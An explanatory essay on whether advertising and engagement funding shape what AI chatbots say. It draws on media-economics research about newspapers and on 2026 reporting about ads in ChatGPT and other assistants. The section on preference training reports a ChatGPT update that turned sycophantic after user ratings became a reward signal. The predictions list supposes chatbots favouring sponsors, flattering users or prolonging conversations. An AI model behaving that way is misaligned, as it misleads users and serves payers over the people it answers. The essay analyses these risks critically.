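# Does advertising and engagement funding shape what AI chatbots and companions say?

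## What is the advertising filter, and what would it predict for a chatbot?

The advertising filter is the claim that newspapers and broadcasters that depend on advertising come to publish what suits advertisers, because outlets that do not suit them run short of money. Edward Herman, an economist, and Noam Chomsky, a linguist, proposed it in 1988 as one part of a larger theory of the American news media. Funding may also influence the answers given by AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer people in ordinary prose, and by companion apps, which offer users an ongoing friendly or romantic relationship with a chatbot. The money for these products may come from advertisers, subscribers or investors who expect heavy use.

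*Manufacturing Consent* (Herman and Chomsky, 1988) describes a "propaganda model" in which news passes through five "filters" before reaching the public. Advertising is the second. The other four are the size, concentrated ownership and profit orientation of media firms; the media's reliance on government, business and approved experts for information; "flak", or complaints, lawsuits and threats that discipline the media; and anticommunism as a national creed.

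### Selection by revenue

Herman and Chomsky's argument starts with newspaper prices. Before advertising grew, the cover price had to meet the cost of production. A publisher who sold space to advertisers could charge readers less than each copy cost to make. A rival without advertisements had to charge more, which hurt sales, and had less money for features, layout and promotion. The cheaper papers took its readers, including many poorer ones whom advertisers did not much want, and the rival shrank or closed. Readers' choices no longer determined which papers survived. Herman and Chomsky, quoting the press historians James Curran and Jean Seaton, say advertisers acquired "a de facto licensing authority".

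Herman and Chomsky's main example is the *Daily Herald*, a British social-democratic paper that disappeared in the 1960s. In its last year it had 4.7 million readers, close to twice the combined readership of the *Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times*. It held 8.1 percent of national daily circulation but only 3.5 percent of net advertising revenue, so a copy of the *Herald* earned less than half the average from advertisers. The case fits the mechanism well, but a newspaper can fail for several reasons, and they blame the lack of advertising only "in large measure".

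A *Herald* reader was worth so little because advertisers pay to reach people who will buy. In 1856, one advertising executive dismissed certain journals because "their readers are not purchasers". More than a century later, Otis Chandler, the publisher of the *Los Angeles Times*, said that giving more attention to minority issues "would not make sense financially". The law professor C. Edwin Baker (1993) quotes this remark in *Private Power, the Press, and the Constitution*, alongside the case of Gannett, a newspaper chain that apparently raised its cover prices partly to shed its least valuable readers. Herman and Chomsky compare the result to a voting system weighted by income.

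Advertisers also tend to avoid programmes with "disturbing controversies" that might spoil the "buying mood", the receptive state they want audiences to be in. The television network NBC once planned a documentary series on environmental problems, at a time when large companies were spending freely on their own environmental publicity. The series found no sponsors. It suggested that corporations might be at fault, while the companies' publicity was meant to reassure. Sponsors can also punish a broadcaster directly, to defend their interests rather than to protect a buying mood. The public television station WNET lost its funding from the conglomerate Gulf + Western in 1985 after it broadcast a film critical of multinationals in poor countries.

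Networks also try to maintain audience "flow", which means keeping people watching from one programme to the next, and this part of the filter may matter more for chatbots than the rest. Herman and Chomsky put the value of one percentage point in the ratings at $80 to $100 million a year. A serious documentary that sends viewers to another channel therefore costs the network money even if no advertiser objects to it.

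Ellman and Germano (2006), in *What Do the Papers Sell?*, turned the argument into a formal economic model, which helps to show when the effect should appear. Take one sensitive topic, say the health risks of smoking, and let *r* run from 0 (no coverage) to 1 (full and accurate coverage). In the simplest case every reader values coverage at *s* per unit, so a newspaper with no competitor can charge *sr*. There are *α* advertisers, and each gains 1 − *tr* from reaching a reader, where *t* measures how far coverage of the topic weakens the advertisement. The newspaper captures a share *ρ* of that gain. Its income per reader is then

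*sr* + *αρ*(1 − *tr*).

An extra unit of coverage earns the newspaper *s* from the reader and loses it *αρt* from advertisers. When *αρt* is larger than *s*, the newspaper earns more by cutting the topic, so accurate news is lost even though every reader in the model wants it.

When newspapers compete, more advertising can reduce bias if it is lucrative enough, because each reader becomes so valuable that rival papers try to win readers with low prices and accurate reporting. Advertisers can undo this by committing in advance to stop advertising in any paper whose coverage of the topic passes a threshold. Competing papers may then under-report the topic as heavily as a monopolist would.

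The benign half of this result assumes that readers can see how accurate each newspaper is. Baker doubts that they can. If readers cannot easily check whether commercial interests have distorted the news, they will keep paying for integrity, and the publisher will profit most by distorting the news while advertising its integrity. Chatbot users seem even less able to check than newspaper readers, since each of them sees only a private conversation and has no common edition to compare it with.

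Advertisers can influence coverage without calling an editor, because outlets that please them have more to spend and editors can learn from watching rivals fail. Herman and Chomsky grant that journalists often work "with complete integrity and goodwill". Herman later restated the theory in Monthly Review's *The Propaganda Model Revisited* as a "decentralized and non-conspiratorial market system", and dismissed the question of intent as "an unmeasurable red herring". Advertisers do intervene directly, as WNET found, but Ellman and Germano, following Baker, report that this is rare compared with self-censorship.

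This makes the theory difficult to test. *Advertiser pressure and control of the news* points out that overt evidence of advertisers' influence can be hard to find because editors anticipate that influence. A lack of such evidence therefore proves little either way, and people who believe the theory may well take it as a sign that editors are complying, whatever the facts. It makes more sense to compare the content of outlets that differ in their funding.

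Critics also call the model conspiratorial, deterministic and too simple, and say it offers no method for weighing one filter against another, according to *The Propaganda Model in the Early 21st Century* (Pedro, 2011). Herman's restatement answers the charge of conspiracy fairly well. The lack of a weighing method is harder to answer, because if a newspaper goes easy on big business, the reason may be its owner, with its advertisers having no influence. Herman also stressed that the model describes what media do and leaves open how far audiences believe them.

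### The audience as the product

Eleven years before *Manufacturing Consent*, the communications scholar Dallas Smythe (1977) argued in *Communications* that advertisers buy people's attention. They pay for audiences of known age, sex, income and habits who will attend to a particular medium at a particular time, and ratings firms such as A.C. Nielsen check that the audience turned up. Articles and programmes are the "free lunch", like the food that saloons once put out to bring in drinkers. They attract people, hold them, and put them in a mood to respond to the advertisements. Chomsky (1989), in *Necessary Illusions*, also describes advertisers as the market and audiences as the product.

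Smythe went further and argued that audiences do unpaid work for advertisers by learning which brands to buy. Of Smythe's claims, the advertising filter depends only on the observation that the reader of an ad-funded paper is not its main customer.

The idea transfers easily to a free chatbot with advertisements. The chatbot's answers are the free lunch that attracts an audience to sell to advertisers. That audience may be more valuable to them than a television audience, because someone who asks which running shoes suit flat feet has directly stated the kind of information that Nielsen had to estimate about viewers.

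This argument applies less easily to a chatbot funded by subscriptions. Graham Murdock (1978), in *Blindspots About Western Marxism*, objected that Smythe had overlooked cinema, popular music, comic books and popular fiction, which depend very little on advertising and sell their content to the public. A subscription chatbot similarly sells its answers to users. The company still faces commercial pressure, since it gains when users return and loses when they cancel, but that pressure comes from subscribers, and evidence of it reveals little about the influence of advertisers.

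### What shapes a chatbot's answers

Nobody picks a chatbot's sentences one by one the way editors pick a newspaper's stories, so funding would have to influence the things that shape many responses at once.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The developer first trains the model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, including press releases, product reviews and advertising copy.

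Next comes preference training, in which the developer adjusts the model towards responses that people, or a second model of their judgements, rate more highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually concrete account of the process for ChatGPT. OpenAI tunes the trained model on examples of ideal responses, then has it answer prompts, scores the answers using several "reward signals", and shifts the model towards the kinds of answers that score well. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets, and this shapes the model's behaviour.

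The system prompt works at a later stage and needs no training. It contains instructions that the platform (the company that runs the chatbot) or a business customer gives the model before the user's first message. It can set the chatbot's name, tone or forbidden subjects, and in principle a preferred brand. When instructions conflict, OpenAI puts the platform's first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that neither developers nor users can override certain hard rules.

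Many chatbots also search the web during a conversation and add the text they find to the model's input. The answer then depends heavily on how the search ranks its results, because the model will probably use a manufacturer's own page that ranks first and cannot use a critical review that the search never returns.

Finally, companies test new versions on live users. In an A/B test, a small group gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one, and the company compares the two. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and patterns of use.

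The industry uses the term "engagement" for patterns of use such as daily active users, messages sent, session length and how often people return. Engagement is a chatbot's closest equivalent to audience flow. High engagement may mean that people find the product useful, but it may also mean that they find it hard to stop using, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone.

A chatbot's answers are sycophantic when they agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage in which Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, says it looks for sycophancy by asking whether Claude will push back, hold a position when challenged, praise ideas in proportion to their merit, and speak frankly. People often enjoy agreement, so training a chatbot on approval can make it sycophantic even if the developer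 doesn't want that. OpenAI thinks something like this happened in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company withdrew the update within days.

ChatGPT carried no advertisements at the time, so the episode is not evidence for the advertising filter, but it does make the general mechanism more believable. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for flattery. The company added user approval as a training measure, which favoured agreeable answers, and ChatGPT became more flattering.

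### Five predictions

Herman and Chomsky told Mullen (2009), in *The Propaganda Model after 20 Years*, that their model would apply increasingly to the internet as advertising grew there. They were thinking of news and websites, which differ from chatbots, but the first step of their argument still applies fairly well. A platform that sells advertising can give answers away, so a rival that charges has to persuade people to pay for something they can get free. If the rest of the argument also applies, an ad-funded chatbot should show the first four tendencies below. The fifth applies to any platform.

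1. Advertisers' products receive favourable treatment. Somebody who asks for a good laptop hears more, or warmer, things about a sponsor's machine than its merits justify.
2. Facts that harm advertisers drop out. The answer omits a recall, a lawsuit or a cheaper rival. Users will find this harder to notice than praise, because there is nothing on the screen to notice.
3. Topics and tone stay fit for selling. Conversations about debt, grief or the conditions in a factory turn brief, bland or cheerful. No particular brand need benefit.
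4. The platform designs the service for the users whom advertisers value, and attends less to the needs of people with little to spend.
5. The platform's own interest in use, loyalty and reputation shapes the answers. The chatbot flatters, prolongs conversations that have run their course, or goes gently on the company that made it.

The first four closely resemble ideas in the older literature. According to Open Library's summary, Baker's book on advertising and the press describes advertisers who punish criticism of their products and political agenda, and reward media for not offending customers, serving higher-income audiences and creating a buying mood.

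The fourth prediction concerns whose needs a chatbot's design serves once people are using it. Finding that the chatbot has millions of poorer users would not refute it, because advertising also widens access. Baker (1992), in *Advertising and a democratic press*, puts advertising's share of newspaper revenue at 60 to 80 percent and concedes that this subsidy made news widely available. A free chatbot could likewise reach people who would never pay for one.

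The fifth extends the original theory. In Herman and Chomsky's second filter, the content favours an outside party that supplies the money, whereas here the platform favours itself. The idea draws partly on audience flow and partly on the first filter, ownership and the pursuit of profit. It should stay separate from the other four because it also covers products that take no advertising. A flattering companion app funded by subscriptions may be a serious problem, but it is not a case of advertisers' influence.

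All five concern a systematic tilt, meaning one that persists across many conversations, runs in one direction, and is caused by the funding. A single strange recommendation doesn't meet the first condition, and mistakes that help sponsors and their competitors equally don't meet the second. Cause is by far the hardest to establish. A model may recommend famous brands because the web is full of them, whether or not anybody has paid. If an experimenter instructs a model to push a sponsor's product and it complies, that doesn't show that any company gives such an instruction. A company's financial motive doesn't show that the company has acted on it, either. Better evidence would come from asking a deployed product the same questions before and after ads are introduced, or from comparing versions with and without ads, while keeping the underlying model the same.

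## Did advertising shape newspaper content as predicted?

Advertising shaped newspaper content as predicted in several well-documented cases, with effects ranging from slight to large. It also seems to have helped American newspapers become independent of the political parties that had earlier funded them. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who counted what newspapers and magazines printed and compared the counts with advertising revenue.

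### Cigarettes and health coverage

Cigarettes were an obvious test case because readers needed news about lung cancer and tobacco companies did not want them to get it. *Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking* (Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin, 1992) estimated how likely each of 99 American magazines was to publish an article on the risks of smoking in a given year, using data from 25 years between 1959 and 1986.

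In an average year, Warner and colleagues found, a magazine without cigarette advertisements had an 11.9 percent chance of running such an article, and a magazine with them had an 8.3 percent chance. After they adjusted for other influences on coverage, the odds of an article were 0.73 times as high in magazines with the advertisements. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 1.30, which includes no effect, so the difference could easily be noise. The gap was much larger among women's magazines, at 11.7 percent without the advertisements and 5.0 percent with them, and the adjusted odds were only 0.13 times as high. The interval of 0.02 to 0.69 leaves the exact size uncertain, but even its upper end implies a sizeable reduction.

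The pattern was also clearer when they looked at how much of a magazine's advertising revenue came from cigarettes. A magazine that got 6 percent of its advertising revenue from cigarettes, the sample average, was 38 percent less likely to cover the risks of smoking in a given year than one with no cigarette advertising (interval 18 to 55 percent).

### Comparing advertisers within one publication

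Readership could also explain these figures. A fashion magazine might attract tobacco companies because of who reads it, and print little about lung disease for the same reason. Warner and colleagues controlled for other factors that might affect coverage, but they may have missed some differences between magazines.

Comparing how a single publication treats different advertisers is more convincing. The owner, editors, readers and politics are the same for every advertiser, so they can't easily explain why a company that buys many pages gets kinder coverage than one that buys few. But shared tastes could also explain the difference. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, imagine a magazine called *Muscle Cars* that carries more advertising from General Motors than from Toyota and gives General Motors better reviews. Its writers may like muscle cars, and General Motors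 may advertise there to reach readers who like them too.

The two economists got round this problem by studying mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it. A fund's fees and past returns are on record, so the economists could allow for most of what a financial journalist might reasonably care about. They collected fund mentions from 1997 to 2002 in three personal finance magazines (*Money*, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* and *SmartMoney*) and two newspapers (the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*). They then tested whether a fund was more likely to get a favourable mention if its parent company had spent more on advertising in that publication over the previous year. Their controls included the fund's returns, fees, size and independent rating, and the company's total advertising spending.

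Advertising shaped content as predicted at all three magazines. When a company spent an extra $1 million on advertising in *Money*, each of its funds was 0.2 percentage points more likely to get a favourable mention, from a base of 0.5 percent. The rise at *SmartMoney* was also 0.2 points, which doubled the chance of a mention there, and at *Kiplinger's* the chance more than doubled. Reuter and Zitzewitz estimate that eight or nine of the hundred funds on *Money*'s annual list of recommendations had displaced funds that advertised less. They estimate that a little under a quarter of favourable mentions at the other two magazines went to funds that had displaced others in this way.

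The estimated effect of advertising was almost exactly zero at the *Wall Street Journal*. At the *New York Times* it was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The *Journal* result is less informative than it looks because the column studied mostly followed the news and rarely recommended anything. Mutual funds also supplied only 3.8 percent of advertising revenue at the *Journal* and 1.1 percent at the *Times*, compared with 15 percent at *Money*, 16 percent at *SmartMoney* and 28 percent at *Kiplinger's*.

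Companies that advertised in the magazines received more praise but not more criticism. If the magazines had simply been responding to readers' interest in the companies whose advertisements they saw, both should have increased. Companies that had just started advertising in *Money* were more likely to appear on its next list than companies that had not. Reuter and Zitzewitz conclude that advertising probably caused the favourable mentions, although they can't rule out a hidden factor because the advertising wasn't assigned at random.

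In 1996 *Kiplinger's* printed statements in which editors at several personal finance publications, including all three in the study, denied that advertisers influenced what they published. The editors may well have believed this, and Reuter and Zitzewitz allow that the bias may have been subconscious. Reuter's earlier study of the magazine *Wine Spectator* suggests how such a bias can arise in small steps. Advertisers' wines scored slightly higher there than their scores in *Wine Advocate*, which takes no advertising, would predict. About half of the gap came from *Wine Spectator*'s choice of which wines to taste a second time.

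This is good evidence for the first of the five predictions, that advertisers' products receive favourable treatment. It is weaker evidence for the second, that facts harmful to advertisers are left out. Advertisers got slightly fewer unfavourable mentions in *Kiplinger's* and *SmartMoney*, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

Car recalls offer a better test of the second prediction. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie, Durante and colleagues found that between 2000 and 2014, American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by manufacturers that had advertised more regularly in the same newspaper over the previous two years. This is persuasive because serving readers' interests should have produced the opposite pattern. If many of a newspaper's readers drive Fords, Ford has a reason to advertise there, but the newspaper also has a reason to report Ford's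 recalls in full.

Miller (2004), as described by Reuter and Zitzewitz, also found no evidence that the press suppressed bad news to protect advertisers. The study looked at companies that the American financial regulator had found guilty of accounting fraud. The press was no less likely to break the story when the company belonged to one of the 15 industries that advertise most. Miller had advertising figures only for whole industries, which makes a real effect easier to miss. Editors might also be less willing to drop a fraud story than a routine recall, because fraud is much bigger news.

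### When the advertiser is a government

Governments also advertise, and they dislike coverage of their own corruption scandals. Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011), in *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, studied the four main newspapers in Argentina from 1998 to 2007. They measured how much of each front page went to corruption scandals involving the government of the day, and compared each newspaper's monthly total with what the government spent on advertising in it that month.

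Newspapers gave scandals less front-page coverage in months when they received more government advertising. An increase of one standard deviation in a newspaper's monthly government advertising, about 260,000 pesos at 2000 values, was associated with 0.23 fewer front pages of scandal coverage that month, or 18 percent of a standard deviation in coverage. An earlier draft by Di Tella and Franceschelli put the reduction at 0.31 of a front page, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

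Political sympathy explains part of the pattern. Argentine presidents gave more advertising to newspapers that leaned their way, and those newspapers would probably have gone easier on them anyway. Di Tella and Franceschelli therefore compared each newspaper with itself under the same president. This comparison produced the 0.23 figure, and the estimate would have been more than twice as large without it. They also found no significant relationship between government advertising and coverage of scandals involving the police, the church and trade unions, which makes it unlikely that newspapers with more government money were simply less interested in scandal.

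Even so, they do not offer a clear causal explanation. The government may prefer to keep its notices away from corruption stories, or a big scandal may raise sales and attract private advertisers who crowd out the government's notices. The result also depends heavily on the presidency of Néstor Kirchner, the last of the four in the study. Under each of the other three, with fewer months of data, the link was not statistically significant on its own. Governments can also do newspapers other favours. Kirchner's government gave the group that owns *Clarín*, the country's best-selling daily, a ten-year extension of its cable television licences. The link with advertising may therefore partly reflect a wider relationship that a car manufacturer could not have with a newspaper.

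### Advertising and independence from political parties

The best evidence on the other side comes from nineteenth-century America, where most newspapers were officially Republican or Democratic. Parties expected their newspapers to support official decisions and kept opposing views out of them. In return, the parties got them better access to political news and a good deal of public money, much of it for printing new local laws. A Brooklyn ordinance let the city pay up to $100,000 (about $1.5 million in 2000 dollars) to four official party newspapers for this printing.

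In *Newspapers and Parties*, Petrova (2011) argues that advertising helped newspapers become independent of political parties. When each reader brings in more advertising revenue, a party subsidy is worth relatively less, and slanted news that drives readers away loses the newspaper more money. Petrova tested this in a 2009 working paper, using an advertising agency's directory that listed the political affiliation, circulation and advertising rates of 7,319 newspapers between 1880 and 1885. Where local advertising was one standard deviation more profitable, a newspaper was 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to call itself independent, depending on the method. Petrova calculates that rising advertising rates within counties account for about a third of the growth in independent newspapers between 1881 and 1886.

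The independent newspapers may simply have been better at charging advertisers. To address this possibility, Petrova used local rules against outdoor advertising, which spread after somebody caused a scandal in 1873 by painting a patent medicine advertisement on a rock near Niagara Falls. These rules pushed businesses towards newspaper advertising for reasons unrelated to newspapers' politics. In Massachusetts, higher advertising rates predicted from these and similar rules were again associated with more independent newspapers. However, the estimated effect rises to between 44 and 73 percentage points, which is so far from the other estimates that it supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

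Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2004), in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, describe the same change over a longer period. They compared coverage of Crédit Mobilier, a railway bribery scandal of the early 1870s, with coverage of Teapot Dome, an oil bribery scandal of the 1920s, and found much less bias and charged language in the Teapot Dome coverage. The share of urban daily newspapers that were independent rose from 11 percent in 1870 to 62 percent in 1920. They attribute these changes to the newspaper industry growing larger and more competitive. This fits Petrova's argument, but it doesn't separate the effect of advertising from other changes in the period.

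This can be true even if advertisers also influence what newspapers print, partly because the studies measure different things. Petrova counted which newspapers declared themselves independent of a party, but an independent newspaper might still avoid criticizing a department store that advertises in it. The alternative to advertising also differed. The *Daily Herald*, Herman and Chomsky's example, relied largely on its readers for revenue and lost out to rivals with more advertising, whereas Petrova's newspapers were choosing between advertisers and a party. An editor may well have more freedom with many local advertisers, none of them essential, than with a single political patron. When judging whether advertising distorts a medium, it therefore helps to consider who would fund it otherwise.

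Advertising was not enough by itself to make newspapers independent. Petrova found fewer independent newspapers in county capitals, even though advertising rates were higher there than in other towns in the same county. The parties had more printing contracts to hand out in the capitals. New newspapers were also more likely to be partisan if they started in 1880 or 1884, when a presidential election made friendly newspapers more useful to the parties.

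### Competition and threats

In several of the theoretical models that Petrova reviews, including one by Besley and Prat (2006), richer advertising makes newspapers more honest, because biased news loses readers and each lost reader now costs the newspaper more. But in Petrova's own theoretical work, a larger advertising market can make newspapers less honest if readers hardly react to bias, because interest groups will pay more to influence a newspaper with more readers.

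In those models, advertisers don't care what newspapers report. In Ellman and Germano's model they do, so competition leads to fuller coverage only until advertisers threaten to leave any newspaper whose coverage goes past a set limit. The threat works because a newspaper that publishes an article past that limit loses all of the advertiser's business, and few articles attract enough readers to make up for the lost revenue.

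Advertisers do sometimes leave in this way. In December 2002 the Argentine newspaper *Río Negro* covered a bribery scandal that implicated the governor of Neuquén province. The province withdrew nearly all its advertising that month, according to a report that Di Tella and Franceschelli quote. Argentina's Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that this had violated the newspaper's right to free speech. *Río Negro* had published its articles despite receiving the province's advertising, but every other editor in the country could see that it lost the money as a result.

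### Objections to the propaganda model

All of these studies test a single filter. The whole propaganda model is much harder to test, and critics complain that almost any outcome can be made to fit it. Herman and Chomsky predicted that scholars would neglect or scorn the model, and in *The Propaganda Model Today*, Pedro-Carañana, Broudy and Klaehn (2018) note with interest that scholars did. But neglect is poor evidence for a theory, because scholars also neglect theories that are wrong.

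Pedro (2011), in *The Propaganda Model in the Early 21st Century Part II*, offers a better defence. All models simplify, and this one identifies five causes that explain general patterns. Pedro suggests reading it as a claim about probabilities that is most accurate on the issues powerful groups care about most, and that must be combined with other factors on other issues. Researchers can test it by comparing coverage of two similar events from about the same time. One application Pedro cites found that the Canadian press played down the killings in East Timor, where Canada had economic and geopolitical interests, and left out Canada's part in them.

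This answers the objection that a single counterexample refutes the model. It gives less support to the advertising filter, because reliance on government sources would predict the same silence about East Timor. If "other factors" may explain the exceptions, somebody also has to name those factors before looking at the coverage, or the model will fit any result.

Pedro says the model does not apply to public media, but also cites research which found that similar filters constrain the BBC and make it serve the elite. The BBC's domestic channels carry no advertising, so if its news leans the same way as commercial broadcasters' news, something other than advertising can produce that lean.

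Other evidence in the same article supports the filter. Curran, Iyengar and colleagues (2009) compared public service television in Scandinavia with more commercial systems. Public service television gave more attention to public affairs and international news, and the gap in knowledge between advantaged and disadvantaged people was smaller in the Scandinavian countries. These findings roughly match the third and fourth predictions, but the study compares whole countries, which also differ in their schools and politics.

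The other main complaint is that the model neglects journalists' professional norms. Pedro-Carañana and colleagues reply that researchers who use it now study professionalism too. Reuter and Zitzewitz give the norms an economic explanation: journalists came to treat favouring advertisers as unethical because the rewards for doing it would otherwise be high. On this view, strong norms are a sign of real commercial pressure, and they can also limit its effect. They might explain why the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* showed no bias towards fund companies. The newspapers' small income from those companies could also explain it, and the study's results can't separate the two explanations. A publication that has strict norms but depends heavily on one industry would make a better test.

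The model's advertising filter can be refuted, whether or not the full model can be. Reuter and Zitzewitz found evidence of advertiser influence at the magazines, but they could have found none, as they did at the newspapers.

### Where the effect is strongest

Dependence on a small group of advertisers is the condition with the most support. It fits the difference between the finance magazines and the newspapers. It also fits the cigarette study, where the share of a magazine's revenue that came from tobacco predicted its coverage better than whether it ran cigarette advertisements. The evidence from Argentina fits less well. In April 2004 the government supplied 29 percent of advertising revenue at *Página 12* and less than 5 percent at *Clarín*, yet the link between advertising and coverage was statistically significant only at *Clarín*. The estimate for *Página 12* was larger but very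 imprecise. *Clarín* may also have depended on the government more than its official advertising suggests, because its owner held licences.

Advertising's influence also seems to depend on what readers can notice. Di Tella and Franceschelli found that government advertising had no reliable relationship with when a newspaper first reported a scandal, only with how much space the scandal got afterwards. Their circulation figures suggest that leaving out a scandal loses readers, since *Clarín* and *La Nación* sold fewer copies in months when they had not reported scandals that a rival already had. Readers can easily tell that a newspaper has missed a story that is on every other front page, but they will hardly notice that a story got a quarter of the page when it deserved half.

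If the correlations reflect real effects, removing one front page of scandal coverage took 1.15 million pesos of advertising and lost the newspaper 2.07 million pesos in sales. This would make financial sense for the newspaper only if printing fewer copies saved enough to cover the difference. Readers who can tell what is missing therefore limit how much influence an advertiser can buy.

The finance magazines faced hardly any such limit. Reuter and Zitzewitz found that the funds that advertising had pushed off the lists would have earned readers about the same returns as the funds that replaced them. Readers would have done significantly better with a plain list of the lowest-fee funds, but they followed the magazines anyway, and a single favourable mention was associated with growth of 7 or 8 percent in a fund's size over the next year. In Ellman and Germano's model, this means that *s*,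 the value readers place on unbiased content, was close to zero for any one choice between two similar funds, so even modest pressure from advertisers could decide it. A similar test of a chatbot would compare its answers about sponsors with its answers about equally good rivals, since a user who asks for one recommendation never learns which product came second.

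## Who pays for chatbots and companion apps, and what are they buying?

Investors, businesses and subscribers pay most of the cost of AI chatbots in late 2026. Advertisers pay a small but quickly growing share. At the end of November, OpenAI, which runs the most widely used chatbot, got roughly 4 to 6 percent of its revenue from advertising. Baker estimates that newspapers used to get 60 to 80 percent of their revenue from advertising.

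Investors probably pay the most. OpenAI expects to spend about $45 billion more than it takes in this year, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Its projected revenue is about $35 billion, so, very roughly, outside money covers more than half of its spending. Investors are buying a share of future profits, so they care what the company might one day earn from the hundreds of millions of people who now use ChatGPT for free.

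### How ChatGPT came to carry ads

In May 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort". On 16 January 2026 the company announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. It promised to always offer a plan without ads, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* points out that this would still allow ads on other paid plans.

The test began in the United States on 9 February. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes separate ads, meaning labelled ads that sit apart from the answer. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation. Logged-in adults see them on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans and the plans for businesses and schools have no ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

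By March the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, even though fewer than 20 percent of users saw one on a given day, according to WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort*. In May OpenAI opened a self-service system that let small businesses buy ads directly. It launched ads in Britain, Brazil, Japan and other countries over the summer and added 31 European countries at the end of August.

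OpenAI announced on 31 August that annualized revenue from ChatGPT ads had reached $1 billion and that tens of thousands of advertisers had joined (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By 24 September, Rijo counted 63 countries on OpenAI's list for advertisers (*OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, 2026). In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the annualized figure was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026).

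All of these figures are annualised run rates, which companies calculate by scaling up revenue from a recent period to a full year. The period can be a quarter, a month or a single day, and Forlini reports that OpenAI would not explain how it calculates its overall run rate. Retailers spend heavily on advertising around Cyber Monday, so the $3 billion figure may well overstate what ChatGPT's ads earn in an ordinary month.

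### What advertisers and subscribers pay for

OpenAI first sold ads by the view or by the click. It then let advertisers aim their spending at "conversions", meaning purchases or other results they want, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). By the end of August, most campaigns were billed by the click or aimed at conversions.

If advertisers pay OpenAI by the view, every extra screen is valuable to it, but if they pay by the click, some conversations are worth far more than others. Two minutes of questions about dishwashers may earn OpenAI more than an evening of talking about a divorce. Click pricing therefore gives OpenAI more reason to attract people who are about to buy something than to keep everybody talking. It still has some reason to keep them talking, because people who use ChatGPT for everything will bring it their shopping questions too.

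Subscribers pay the same fee however much they use a chatbot, while the company pays for the computing power behind every answer. The most profitable subscriber may therefore be one who asks a few questions a week and never cancels. Long conversations help a subscription business only if they make people more likely to subscribe or renew. OpenAI also sells developers access to its models and charges them by usage, so it earns more when they use the models more.

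### Other assistants

OpenAI's competitors make money from advertising in different ways. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compared the official documentation for several services in May 2026. The table below combines that comparison with later news about Google.

| Service | Who pays | What they buy | Use that brings in money |
|---|---|---|---|
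| ChatGPT Free and Go | Advertisers, plus a fee from Go users | Labelled ads below answers | Views, clicks and purchases |
| ChatGPT Plus and above | Users and employers | Access without ads | New subscriptions and renewals |
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisers | Labelled ads below answers | Views, clicks and purchases |
| Google AI Overviews | Advertisers | Ads above, below and sometimes within AI summaries of search results | Views, clicks and purchases |
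| Google Gemini app | Subscribers; no ads yet | More capable versions | New subscriptions and renewals |
| Meta AI | Advertisers on Meta's other apps | Better-targeted ads outside the chat | What users reveal about their interests |
| Claude | Subscribers and businesses | Access without ads | Renewals and business usage |

Microsoft chooses Copilot's ads based on the whole conversation so far and introduces each one with a line explaining how it relates to the discussion. Google shows ads in AI Overviews to everyone by default and takes them from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns. Many of these advertisers were buying Google ads long before it had AI summaries, so Google, unlike OpenAI, did not need to build a new customer base.

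Google has also tested ads in AI Mode, a version of its search engine that works like a chatbot. Its separate Gemini app did not carry ads in early December 2026, but Google is preparing them. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, found that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was hiring an engineering director to develop ads for the app. The listing described using several messages from a conversation to choose relevant ads. Google later made the job title less explicit but kept the description of the advertising work. The listing shows what Google intends, but the company could still change the design or drop it.

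Google can use much more than the conversation to target ads. *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* (Sattelberg, 2026) reported in October that the company would use information from people's email and photos if they turned on a feature called Personal Intelligence.

Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and other content they see across its apps, such as Facebook and Instagram. Somebody who tells Meta AI about a plan to take up hiking might later see an ad for boots on Instagram. Qiu and Mei found no official sign that advertisers could pay to appear in Meta AI's answers or to rank higher in them. This arrangement is close to Smythe's idea of the audience as the product, except that Meta sells the audience outside the chat.

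This arrangement gives Meta little reason to have the chatbot praise a particular boot, because the advertiser is paying for the Instagram ad. But Meta does have a reason to want people to talk to the chatbot often and reveal a lot about themselves. A test of Meta AI's product recommendations could show no bias towards sponsors even if advertising money had strongly influenced how the chatbot gets people to talk about themselves. The fifth prediction, about use and loyalty, is therefore a better test for Meta AI than the first.

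Qiu and Mei also found no official documentation of paid ads inside Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. X sells advertising elsewhere on its site and charges subscribers for fuller access to Grok. Perplexity, an AI search company, lets American users buy products within its answers but says that advertisers cannot pay to appear among them. Anthropic has committed to keeping ads out of Claude.

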